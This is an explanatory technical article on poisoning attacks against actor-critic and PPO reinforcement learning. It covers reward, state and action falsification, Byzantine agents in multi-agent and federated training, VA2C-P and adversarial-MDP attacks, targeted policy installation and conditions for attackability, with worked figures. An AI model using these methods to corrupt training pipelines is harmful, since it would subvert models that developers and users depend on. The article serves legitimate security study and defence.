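# Poisoning, trust-region and convergence attacks on actor-critic learning and proximal policy optimisation

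## How actor-critic methods and PPO learn, and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward later. Actor-critic methods are a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and one of the most popular is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers have since used it to train large language models.

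Every such program learns from a record of experience, which an attacker may tamper with. The attacker might change the rewards in the record, or join a group of learners and send the others false information. Poisoning means corrupting what a learner trains on so that its learned behaviour changes. Following one round of training without an attacker helps show where the corruption enters and how far it spreads.

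### State, action, reward, policy and return

The learner, called an agent, interacts with an environment, such as a simulator, a game or a stream of users. At each step it observes a state s (for example, a robot's joint angles and speeds), takes an action a (a set of motor torques) and receives a reward R and the next state, s′. The policy, or actor, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters, θ.

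Grabbing the largest immediate reward is often a bad plan, so the agent aims for a high return, which adds up the rewards to come and gives later ones less weight:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from s if it keeps following its current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Its sign determines whether training makes the action more or less likely, so almost everything that follows depends on it.

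### One actor-critic update

The agent has to estimate its value function. It could play each episode to the end and add up the rewards, but these totals vary a lot from run to run. Actor-critic methods train a second estimator, the critic, and use its predictions in place of the full totals. The idea goes back to a two-part pole-balancing system that Barto and colleagues built in 1983, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

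Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple version of the loop, advantage actor-critic. Stripped to a single step, it runs as follows.

1. Collect experience. In state s the agent draws an action a from its policy, and the environment returns R and s′.
2. Compute the temporal-difference error, δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s). The sum R + γV(s′) is a fresh estimate of what s was worth, made one step later and with one real reward in it. The error δ is the gap between that estimate and the old one.
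3. Update the critic: V(s) ← V(s) + α_c δ, where α_c is the critic's learning rate. A neural-network critic takes a gradient step in the same direction.
4. Form the advantage. In the simplest version δ itself serves as a one-sample estimate of A(s, a).
5. Update the actor: θ ← θ + α_a δ ∇ log π(a|s), where α_a is the actor's learning rate and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave the action. A positive δ makes the action more probable next time; a negative δ makes it less probable.

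Changing a single recorded reward can reverse an update. Suppose the critic has V(s) = 5 and V(s′) = 6, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. The fresh estimate is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, so δ = +1.4. With α_c = 0.1, the critic moves V(s) up to 5.14, and the actor makes the action more likely. If an attacker changes the recorded reward from 1 to −1, the fresh estimate drops to 4.4 and δ becomes −0.6. The critic then moves V(s) down to 4.94, and the actor makes a good action less likely.

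The damage also spreads to earlier states. V(s) is now 0.2 lower than it would have been, so when the agent next reaches s from an earlier state, that state's temporal-difference error is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 lower, even though the attacker did not change the reward there.

PPO usually forms the advantage from a longer stretch of experience, with a method called generalised advantage estimation:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

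The setting λ, between 0 and 1, trades bias against noise. Raising it makes advantage estimates rely more on observed rewards and less on the critic. It also determines how far back a false reward affects these estimates within a single batch. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the advantage of an action taken ten steps earlier changes by about 54% of the falsification. A lower λ reduces the effect on earlier actions but increases reliance on the critic, which an attacker may also have corrupted.

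Murphy advises letting the critic learn faster than the actor, since otherwise the critic lags behind and evaluates a policy that has already changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits Konda and Tsitsiklis with the first convergence proof, in 2000, for actor-critic learning that approximates its functions instead of storing them in a table. Their proof also requires the critic to learn much faster than the actor, and the critic's form must be compatible with the actor's. It establishes convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but the policy there need not be the best available. If an attacker replaces the true rewards with a consistent false set, the learner can still converge smoothly, but to a stationary point of the wrong objective.

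### The limits that PPO and TRPO place on an update

Collecting experience takes a lot of time and computation, so engineers want to take many gradient steps on each batch. But the batch was collected with the old policy, and after a few steps it is a poor sample of how the new policy behaves. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the plain actor objective often produced destructively large changes to the policy.

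PPO deals with this through the probability ratio r, the new policy's probability of a recorded action divided by the old policy's. (The ratio r has nothing to do with the reward R.) At the start of an update r = 1 for every sample. For each sample, PPO maximises

min( rA, clip(r, 1−c, 1+c) A )

averaged over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1−c with 1−c and any ratio above 1+c with 1+c, and c is the clip range.

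If c = 0.2 and an action with advantage A = 2 is 1.3 times as probable under the new policy as under the old one, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective takes the minimum, 2.4. Raising r to 1.4 would leave it at 2.4, so the gradient is zero and this sample contributes nothing to the policy update.

The limit works on one side only, as the other combinations show:

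| r | A | rA | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none (zero gradient) |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises r |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers r |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none (zero gradient) |

PPO's clipping removes a sample's gradient once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that the advantage A favours. If the policy has moved in the opposite direction, the sample keeps its full gradient, which pushes the policy back. A false reward changes A, so it can change which direction the update treats as correct.

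Schulman and colleagues measured the benefit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the agent worse than random. The average was 0.82 with a clip range of c = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. These runs had no attacker, so they show which clip range best handles ordinary noise.

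PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), bounds the whole policy's movement explicitly. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, pose each update as a constrained problem:

maximise the average of rA, subject to average KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ d

A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy. The KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. For one state, it sums π_old × log(π_old/π_new) over the actions. The trust-region constraint limits the average of this sum over the states the old policy visits.

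Suppose a policy that chooses between two actions changes its probabilities from 50/50 to 60/40. The probability ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which are the limits of PPO's usual clip range. The KL divergence is about 0.02, and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.1. For comparison, Schulman and colleagues report that the first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot changed the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.02.

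TRPO is based on a theorem that the new policy's return is at least the surrogate estimate, computed from the old policy's data, minus a penalty. The penalty is 4γA_max/(1−γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any state, where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. Any update that raises this lower bound must also raise the real return. At γ = 0.99, however, the factor is 39,600 × A_max, which is so large that the policy would barely move. Schulman and colleagues therefore used a KL constraint instead of the penalty in the practical algorithm. They constrained the average KL divergence rather than the largest because enforcing a limit at every state is impractical. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, so its guarantee no longer applies if an attacker shifts them, even though the update can still satisfy the KL constraint.

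*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clip as an approximate trust region that avoids TRPO's compute-intensive second-order calculations. However, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that clipping alone does not enforce a trust region.

### How several learners are connected

An attacker can corrupt a single learner only through its own data or parameters. A group of learners gives the attacker more routes, which depend on what the learners share.

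A hostile agent needs only a shared environment to influence other agents' training. Even if warehouse robots exchange no messages, one robot's choices change the states and rewards that the others experience. A message filter would not detect this attack because it works purely through the hostile agent's behaviour.

Other groups of agents exchange critic parameters. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, study agents that all observe the state and everyone's actions but keep their rewards private. Each agent updates a critic from its own reward, sends the parameters to its neighbours in a communication network, and averages the parameters it receives (the consensus step). This lets the group estimate the team's average reward without any agent disclosing its own. However, because rewards are private,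 an agent cannot check the parameters it receives against the rewards that supposedly produced them.

In another common arrangement, workers train on their own data and send parameters or updates to a central server, which merges them and sends the result back. Federated learning works this way so that the raw data can stay with its owners. Centralised training of a robot team also uses a coordinator, but Figura and colleagues point out that the usual methods assume the agents share their rewards. In federated reinforcement learning, poisoning can exploit the merging rule as well as the learning process, according to the literature review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

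Finally, learners can pool experience. In ordinary PPO, N parallel actors each run the same policy for T steps, and the update uses all N × T steps. This adds no new party to trust if one organisation runs all the actors, but any outsider who runs one can submit invented experience. Separate groups that train language models on one another's answers face the same risk. They sometimes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several answers to one prompt instead of using a critic.

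Researchers call the worst kind of participant a Byzantine agent, a term borrowed from distributed computing. Figura and colleagues define it as an agent that may send arbitrary information, different to each neighbour, and may follow any policy. The honest agents do not know which agents are Byzantine, or how many there are. The definition covers broken machines and hijacked communication links as well as saboteurs, so it sets a demanding standard for a defence.

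### What an attacker can touch, know and want

Any claim that an attack or defence works depends on a threat model, which states what and how much the attacker can alter, what it knows and what it is after. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, defined one for PPO-type learners. In each round, their attacker reads the batch of collected experience and can change its states, actions or rewards before the learner updates. They illustrate these three kinds of change with a recommender system. The last two rows below extend the scheme to groups of learners.

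| What the attacker alters | Example | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| States | A teenager's recorded age goes up | The update applies to the wrong state |
| Actions | A fake item appears among the recommendations | Credit goes to an action the policy never chose |
| Rewards | A user's click disappears, or a false one appears | The temporal-difference error |
| Messages | An agent sends false critic parameters | The neighbour's critic, then its advantages |
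| Updates | A worker sends an invented update to the server | The merged policy or critic |

"Action poisoning" has a second meaning. In the literature that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reviews, the attacker changes the agent's action before the environment receives it, so the environment responds normally to an action the agent didn't choose. Attackers may also alter the environment's rules, such as the probability that a given action leads to a given state.

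Attackers are usually divided into white-box and black-box according to what they know. The white-box attacker of Sun and colleagues knows the learner's algorithm and its current policy. Their black-box attacker sees the learner's experience but not its policy, and has to build an imitation of the learner from that experience. Neither knows the rules of the environment. Much of the earlier work assumed an attacker who knew those rules completely, which is plausible for a problem with few states but hard to believe for a large simulator. Strong assumptions are still useful for testing defences, because a defence that survives an all-knowing attacker will also survive one with the same powers but less knowledge. However, an attack that needs total knowledge may never happen outside a laboratory.

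An attacker aims either to lower the learner's reward (non-targeted poisoning) or to make it learn a particular target policy (targeted poisoning). Sun and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, non-targeted poisoning is usually harder. An attacker with a target policy can measure directly how close the learner is to it, but an attacker who wants the lowest possible reward must first find the worst behaviour, which is as hard as the victim's own learning problem. In their example, the action with the smaller immediate reward leads, several steps later, to a much larger reward, so a short-sighted attacker who pushed the learner towards that action would end up helping the learner. The attacker also has to plan without the data it will later need, because future experience depends on a policy that training has not yet produced.

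Papers measure the attacker's budget in different units. Sun and colleagues limit the number of updates that the attacker may poison, and separately limit the attack power κ, the largest change it may make to the data of one update. Other work fixes the corrupted share ε, the fraction of training episodes or data that the attacker controls. If one of twenty equal contributors of experience is malicious, ε = 0.05. The same ε can describe very different attacks. An attacker who controls 5% of episodes leaves the other 95% clean, but one who controls 5% of individual steps may affect every episode.

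*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) notes earlier findings that reward poisoning with a bounded budget is sometimes infeasible in problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. Those findings do not settle whether the same is true of a policy network with thousands of parameters.

### Attacks on a finished policy

Much of the security literature on reinforcement learning studies how to fool a policy after training has ended, rather than how to interfere with training. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker adds small perturbations to the states that a trained policy receives, aiming to minimise its total reward. If the attacker cannot see inside the target, it trains a substitute policy and develops the perturbations on that. For example, it can use a policy trained with deep Q-learning as a substitute for an unknown PPO policy.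 *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar attack to a team of agents, and limits both the number of compromised agents and the size of each perturbation. It counts an attack as effective if safety costs rise, and as stealthy if the reward stays about the same.

In both papers the policy never changes, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the perturbation stops. Poisoning changes the policy, which keeps misbehaving after the attacker has left. We can therefore infer little about one kind of attack from results on the other. For example, a high success rate for state perturbations at run time is no evidence about poisoned training.

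A few attacks share features of both poisoning and run-time attacks. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new task from a history of recent steps supplied as input, with their parameters fixed. The attacker corrupts the rewards in a share ε of the steps at test time. This has the timing of a run-time attack, but it works like poisoning because the agent learns from the corrupted rewards.

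### Two labels that cross several literatures

"Trust-region manipulation" and "convergence attack" are descriptive labels, not names of established families of attacks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what they perturb: the state space, the action space, the reward function or the model. The two labels instead describe an attack's effects on the update and over the course of training.

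Trust-region manipulation covers attacks whose effect depends on how a clip or a KL bound treats corrupted data. A convergence attack prevents learning from converging, slows it down, or makes it converge to a point the attacker prefers. The evidence for both comes from research on reward poisoning, Byzantine agents and federated training, which make different assumptions. Reward-poisoning results typically assume a limit on how much the attacker can change the rewards, while Byzantine-agent results typically assume a limit on how many of an agent's neighbours are malicious but let those neighbours send anything. A guarantee proved under one of these assumptions does not carry over to the other.

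## Poisoning the training data of a single learner

The simplest target is a single learner with one stream of experience, but it is still harder to poison than an image classifier. An attacker with access to a classifier's training set can work out the most damaging changes before training begins. An agent that learns online collects its data during training, using its current policy, so the attacker has to choose changes as the data arrives.

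### Why online learning is hard to poison

The attacker usually cares about the policy at the end of training, but at each update can alter only the current batch because later batches do not exist yet.

The samples also depend on one another. A false reward changes which actions the agent favours, and so which states it visits and what it trains on afterwards, whereas a mislabelled photograph doesn't change which photographs a classifier sees next. Sun and colleagues point out that the same amount of corruption can therefore do more damage than it would to a classifier, but can also end up helping the learner, as in their example of the short-sighted attacker.

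Finally, the attacker rarely knows how the environment responds to actions. Experimenting to find out would be far too expensive in a field such as financial market making, so the learner's own experience is the attacker's only source of information.

Earlier attacks each avoided at least one of these problems. In 2017 Behzadan and Munir perturbed the states seen by a deep Q-network, a learner that estimates Q(s, a) and picks the action with the highest value. They treated each action like a label in a classifier and ignored its effect on later steps. Ma and colleagues (2019) poisoned the rewards in a fixed batch, so they had no future data to account for. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a Q-learning agent during training, using false rewards that adapted to its progress. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) also poisoned online learners, but both groups assumed the attacker knew the environment's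 rules. According to Sun and colleagues, no practical attack existed against deep learners that improve a policy directly, a family that includes PPO.

### VA2C-P: the ideal attack and a workable one

Sun and colleagues built Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P) to fill that gap. They start from the attack they would like to carry out. Suppose training consists of K updates and the attacker may poison M of them. At update k, an ideal attacker would solve this problem:

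- choose false data for updates k to K
- so as to minimise the weighted sum of the attacker's losses after each update
- where each new policy is whatever the learner's algorithm produces from the data it receives
- with at most M poisoned updates in all, and no batch changed by more than the attack power κ.

The attacker's loss is the learner's expected return if the aim is to ruin the policy, or the learned policy's distance from a target policy if the aim is to install that target. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the false data to minimise this loss, knowing that the learner will maximise its own objective on that data.

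An attacker that does not know the environment cannot solve this problem directly, because doing so requires batches that do not exist yet. Choosing the best M of K updates is also a combinatorial problem of a generally intractable kind. VA2C-P therefore splits the problem into two smaller decisions at each update: how to falsify the current batch, and whether to use some of the attack budget on it.

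### The attacker's own critic

To decide how to falsify a batch, the attacker looks only one update ahead. It wants the next policy to have the lowest possible return, so it needs a way to judge a policy that nobody has run yet. The learner's critic is no use for this, since it has been fitting false data. But the attacker sees the true experience before changing it, and can train an accurate critic of its own. It then estimates its loss as the batch average of

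r × (G − V_att)

where r is the probability ratio between the poisoned next policy and the current one, G is the true discounted return that followed the action, and V_att is the value from the attacker's critic. G − V_att is an estimate of the advantage, so this is PPO's objective without the clip. The learner tries to make it large and the attacker tries to make it small.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and their true advantages are +2 and −2. A clean update that moves the policy to 60/40 gives probability ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, so the average of ratio times advantage is (2.4 − 1.6)/2 = +0.4. If false rewards move the policy to 40/60, the average is −0.4. The attacker searches for changes within κ that minimise this average.

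For vanilla policy gradient, the simplest method of this kind, Sun and colleagues can write a formula for how each reward affects the next policy. PPO's update has no such formula. The attack is slow because the attacker has to change one reward at a time slightly, rerun the update on its own copy of the learner, and measure how the loss changes.

An attack planned only one update ahead always stays within the attacker's limits, but it may also be weaker than the best long-run attack. Under simplifying assumptions, Sun and colleagues show that it can be optimal only if the changes that most hurt the next policy also hurt later policies. The attacker can check whether this holds only afterwards.

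### The stability radius and the choice of updates

Some updates are easier to disturb than others. The stability radius of an update is the least attack power that can move the next policy by more than a set amount D in at least one state.

The change in reward an attacker needs can depend heavily on how strongly the policy already favours the recorded action. In a small example, a policy with a single parameter chooses between two actions and learns from one recorded step at a learning rate of 0.1. If the policy gives each action a 50% chance, the attacker has to change the reward by about 0.8 to shift the next policy's probabilities by 0.01. If the policy already picks the recorded action 95% of the time, the same shift takes a change of about 40.

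Sun and colleagues connect the size of the policy change to lost value, using the theorem behind TRPO. If D is a total variation distance and the attack power stays below the stability radius, the loss in expected return is at most

4γA_max D²/(1−γ)² + 2D Σ_s g(s) max_a |A(s, a)|

Here the advantages are those of the clean next policy, A_max is their largest absolute value, and g(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. These visit counts sum to 1/(1−γ), so the second term is at most 2DA_max/(1−γ).

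With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, a change of D = 0.001 can lower the return by at most about 0.24. The bound rises to about 6 at D = 0.01 and 416 at D = 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot fall by more than 100, so the bound at D = 0.1 is useless. The paper's main text gives only the squared term, which leaves out most of the bound when D is small. At D = 0.001, the linear term supplies 0.2 of the 0.24.

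The bound means that an attack that barely moves the policy can't do much harm. A large move isn't necessarily harmful, since the new policy might be just as good, but VA2C-P assumes it is as a rule of thumb. At each update the attacker prepares the best false batch it can, computes the next policy with and without it, and measures the average distance between the two. It then compares this distance with those from earlier updates. For example, if it can still poison 30 of the remaining 100 updates, it attacks when the distance is among the top 30% so far.

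### What VA2C-P did to the learners

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on vanilla policy gradient, A2C (a version of the advantage actor-critic loop), ACKTR (an actor-critic method with a trust region) and PPO. The tasks came from Gym, a standard collection of test environments. They were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), and making three simulated robots move (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah). The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, and each learner made about a thousand updates. All results are averages over 10 random seeds.

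The experiments compared VA2C-P with two weaker attackers that chose which updates to poison at random. One changed the rewards in an arbitrary direction, and the other used the attacker's critic to design the false data. Designing the data with the critic lowered the learners' rewards more than random poisoning did, and choosing vulnerable updates lowered them further in almost every case. The rule of thumb about policy change therefore seems to hold in practice, at least on these tasks.

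Random poisoning often had little effect, and in at least one setting it helped the learner. Sun and colleagues attribute that improvement to unknown future data and dependent samples. With A2C on Hopper, random poisoning had almost no visible effect on the robot, while VA2C-P with the same budget stopped it from hopping forward. Anyone who tests a learner by randomly perturbing its rewards will therefore tend to overestimate its robustness.

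For rewards, κ limits the root-mean-square change across the batch. In an episode of 1,000 steps, κ = 1 allows the attacker to change every reward by 1, or a single reward by about 32. The limit for actions is less clear. In the appendix's example, κ = 0.1 lets the attacker flip up to 10% of the actions in CartPole, but the printed formula divides by the square root of the number of actions, which would allow only 1%.

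Several variations also worked:

- **Black-box attack.** With only an imitation of the learner to work from, the attacker did less damage than with full access, but the effect was still clear. However, this attacker does know which algorithm the learner uses.
- **Switching targets.** An attacker who can alter states, actions and rewards, and picks the most vulnerable of the three at each update, could do much better than one who sticks to a single kind.
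- **Reused experience.** Soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains on a store of old experience, also lost reward when the attacker could poison every batch it drew.

For targeted poisoning, Sun and colleagues tried to teach agents in CartPole and LunarLander to always go right. VA2C-P succeeded by altering states, actions or rewards. For comparison, they adapted Behzadan and Munir's method, which alters each state until the network ranks the target action first. The adapted method mostly failed, even with much larger changes. A deep Q-network always takes its top-ranked action, so ranking the target action slightly above the others is enough to make the agent choose it. A policy-gradient agent draws its actions at random, so if the altered state raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the agent still does something else 49% of the time. "Always go right" is a very simple policy, and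 these tests don't show whether VA2C-P could teach a more complex one.

### Giving the learner a different task

A VA2C-P attacker computes new false rewards for every batch it might poison. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) proposes a simpler approach, in which the attacker chooses a false reward function before training starts and keeps it fixed.

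A reinforcement-learning task is formally a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and rewards. The attacker changes only the rewards, adding to each true reward the amount needed to turn it into the false one. The learner then trains on a consistent but wrong task, which Xu and colleagues call an adversarial MDP. A good learner solves this false task correctly and so ends up with a bad policy for the real one.

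The attacker therefore only needs to know that the victim's algorithm works, not which algorithm it is. This is a stricter black-box attack than VA2C-P, where the attacker has to know whether the victim runs PPO or another algorithm.

The attacker also needs a false task that it can maintain by falsifying few rewards. Suppose an agent can turn right for a reward of 1 or left for 0.6, and the attacker wants it to turn left. If the attacker adds 1 to the reward for turning left, the agent learns to turn left, and the attacker then has to falsify nearly every reward for the rest of training. Subtracting 1 from the reward for turning right also teaches the agent to turn left, but the attacker then only has to act when the agent experiments with turning right. If the agent does so in 2% of steps, the attacker falsifies 2% of the rewards.

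Xu and colleagues use this to bound ε, the expected share of corrupted timesteps. Let x be the share of steps in which the learner strays from the best action in the false task, and p the probability that it fails to learn the task at all. With a finite set of actions and a large enough penalty, ε is at most (1−p)x + p, or about 3% when x = 2% and p = 1%. A faster learner explores bad actions less, so the attacker needs to corrupt fewer timesteps.

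They tested two attacks built on this principle. In action evasion, the attacker picks a policy, usually a random one, and penalises the agent for doing what that policy would do. In a maze where only one turning leads to the exit, this may teach the agent to avoid that turning. In action inducing, the attacker penalises every action except those a randomly generated policy would choose, so the agent learns to copy aimless behaviour. As a baseline, they applied penalties at random times. These have little effect because they lower the reward for every action by the same amount on average. If all episodes have the same length, the ranking of policies doesn't change.

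### How much corruption it took

Xu and colleagues ran their attacks on eight tasks with several deep learners, and mostly corrupted between 0.5% and 20% of timesteps. PPO was one of the learners on the four simulated robots. They scored each run by the true rewards of the best policy the learner reached at any point. This score can understate the damage, because the learner receives only false rewards and might not identify its best policy.

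Random timing usually left performance close to normal. Action evasion and action inducing usually lowered it, with some failures, such as against a deep Q-learner on LunarLander. The drop was sharp on Hopper for SAC and TD3, another actor-critic method that reuses old experience. Both reach about 3,500 there without an attack.

| Share of timesteps corrupted | SAC, random timing | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing | TD3, random timing | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing |
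|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

Each score is the average over 10 runs.

Corrupting 0.1% of the rewards did almost nothing, while corrupting 2% with action evasion destroyed both policies. Action inducing, however, hurt both learners less at 2% than at 1%. SAC's results at 1% also varied a lot between runs, so the average of 2,220 probably combines some runs that collapsed with others that barely suffered.

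These percentages understate the attacks' severity, because the attacker changed few rewards but could change each one a great deal. Across the eight tasks, the largest permitted change was roughly three to seven times the range of average reward per step that Xu and colleagues list for the task. A monitor for outlying rewards might well detect such changes, although Xu and colleagues also limited the total change per episode.

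The tabulated results for PPO come from a different test, in which Xu and colleagues compared their attack with VA2C-P on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. They used VA2C-P's kind of budget, a limit on the change per batch, so these figures don't show what a small share of corrupted timesteps does to PPO. Its average reward per episode over the whole of training was:

- 30.07 without an attack
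- 25.49 under black-box VA2C-P
- 14.75 under action evasion with a random policy
- 7.08 when the attacker penalised the choices of a moderately good policy
- −2.16 when it penalised the choices of an expert policy.

The last two require the attacker to have a good policy for the task before training begins, which a true black-box attacker would not. Even so, the random version cut PPO's reward by about half, compared with 15% for VA2C-P, and took 136 seconds to compute instead of 7,050. A plausible reason is that false rewards that stay the same throughout training keep pushing the policy in one direction, while those that VA2C-P recomputes for each batch may partly undo one another. PPO's clip limits how far each update goes, but the effect of the false rewards still adds up over many updates.

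Xu and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of every reward until the budget ran out, a method other researchers had used to test a filtering defence. With 1% of timesteps corrupted, SAC on Hopper scored 3,521, slightly above its clean score of 3,496. Withstanding this attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker can corrupt only a few rewards.

### Teaching a chosen policy

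Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the adversarial MDP to install a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker subtracts from the true reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target action. Xu and Singh prove that this false task gives the target policy the widest margin over other policies of any false task that obeys the same limit on changes.

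They tested a randomly generated target policy, a moderately good one and an expert one. An attacker may have reason to teach even an expert policy, because it can perform well and still do something its owner would not want. In the table below, distance runs from 0 (the agent always takes the target action) to 1. The last column gives the range of average reward per step from Xu and colleagues, for scale.

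| Task and learner | Target | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step | Reward range per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, deep Q-learning | random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Acrobot, deep Q-learning | expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| CartPole, deep Q-learning | expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Hopper, DDPG | random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 |
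| Hopper, DDPG | expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Walker2d, SAC | random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Walker2d, SAC | expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 5 |

Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, and DDPG is an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The attack brought every learner closer to its target. Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited, which fits some rows much better than others. On Acrobot with a random target, the attacker changed rewards very little. On Walker2d with an expert target, the average change was nearly twice the task's normal range of reward per step, and the agent was still some way from the target.

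The effects of poisoning can persist after the attack ends. Xu and Singh gave the attacker a fixed total budget on MountainCar and HalfCheetah. When the budget ran out, the agents drifted away from the target only slowly, because by then they rarely tried other actions and so rarely saw the true rewards that would have corrected them. An attacker that also added a reward bonus for target actions used up its budget much sooner, and the agents recovered faster.

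The learners in that test, a deep Q-learner and TD3, store old experience and train on it repeatedly. PPO discards each batch after using it, so false rewards would affect it afterwards only through its networks and reduced exploration, and it may recover sooner. The one PPO test of this targeted attack was again on Swimmer, where the target was a policy that outputs the same action in every state. The attack did about as well as VA2C-P and ran about 50 times faster.

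### When reward poisoning is possible at all

The attacks described so far mostly worked. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a cleverer attacker might have succeeded. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* shows exactly when reward poisoning can succeed in linear MDPs. In these tasks, d numbers called features describe each state-action pair. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. Tasks small enough to write out as a table are a special case, with a separate feature for each state-action pair.

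The result concerns no-regret learners, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as training goes on. A task is attackable for a given target policy if an attacker can make any such learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with a total attack cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T.

To test for this, one looks for false reward weights that satisfy three conditions:

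1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action has a higher Q-value than any other action, by a margin of at least m.
2. The target policy's own actions keep their true rewards in those states.
3. The false weights are no larger than the true weights are allowed to be.

The task is attackable exactly when the largest achievable m is positive. Finding this maximum is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve when there are finitely many states and actions.

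If m is positive, the attacker gives the learner false rewards only when the learner departs from the target. A no-regret learner departs less and less often, so the total amount of poisoning stays small. This attack reuses the adversarial MDP idea and adds a test for whether a suitable false task exists.

A one-step example shows why the other direction holds. Suppose a single feature has a value of 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative, and its true weight is 0.8, so the true rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. Each time the learner takes the target action and receives 0.4, it gets more evidence that the weight is 0.8, and therefore that the alternative is worth 0.8. The attacker would have to keep falsifying rewards forever to hide this. The margin is −0.4, and the task is robust. If the two actions had separate features instead, the learner would learn nothing about one from taking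 the other. The attacker could then make the alternative look worthless with little falsification, so the task would be attackable.

So a learner that generalises from one action to another can be protected by that generalisation, even with no defence built in. The proof makes the same point with LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs. If a cheap attack on it succeeded, the estimates it had learned would themselves supply false weights with a non-negative margin, which contradicts a negative one. (A separate argument covers a margin of exactly zero.)

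The condition also accounts for older results on small tabular problems, where Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker must be able to change each reward by more than a certain threshold. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* recovers this result with a margin of 2/(1+γ) times the difference between the allowed change and the threshold.

A "robust" task may still be vulnerable to an attacker who tampers by a steady amount in every episode. The label also applies to only one target policy at a time, so an attacker may fail to teach the learner one policy but succeed with another. It doesn't cover attackers who only want the learner to do badly.

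The condition assumes that the attacker knows the task. For an attacker who has to estimate it, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* describes a two-stage attack. The amount of poisoning it requires grows in proportion to T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes, so sixteen times as many episodes would require about eight times as much poisoning. This guarantee assumes a particular type of learner and several other conditions. If the attack fails, the task may still be attackable by other means.

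### Beyond linear tasks

Because few realistic tasks are linear, the researchers tested the condition more widely by training a model to find approximately linear features for HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, then applying the condition to the result. The attacker's targets included making the cheetah run backwards and sending the car up the wrong hill. The researchers collected 100 learned versions with each predicted outcome and ran up to 20,000 episodes on each.

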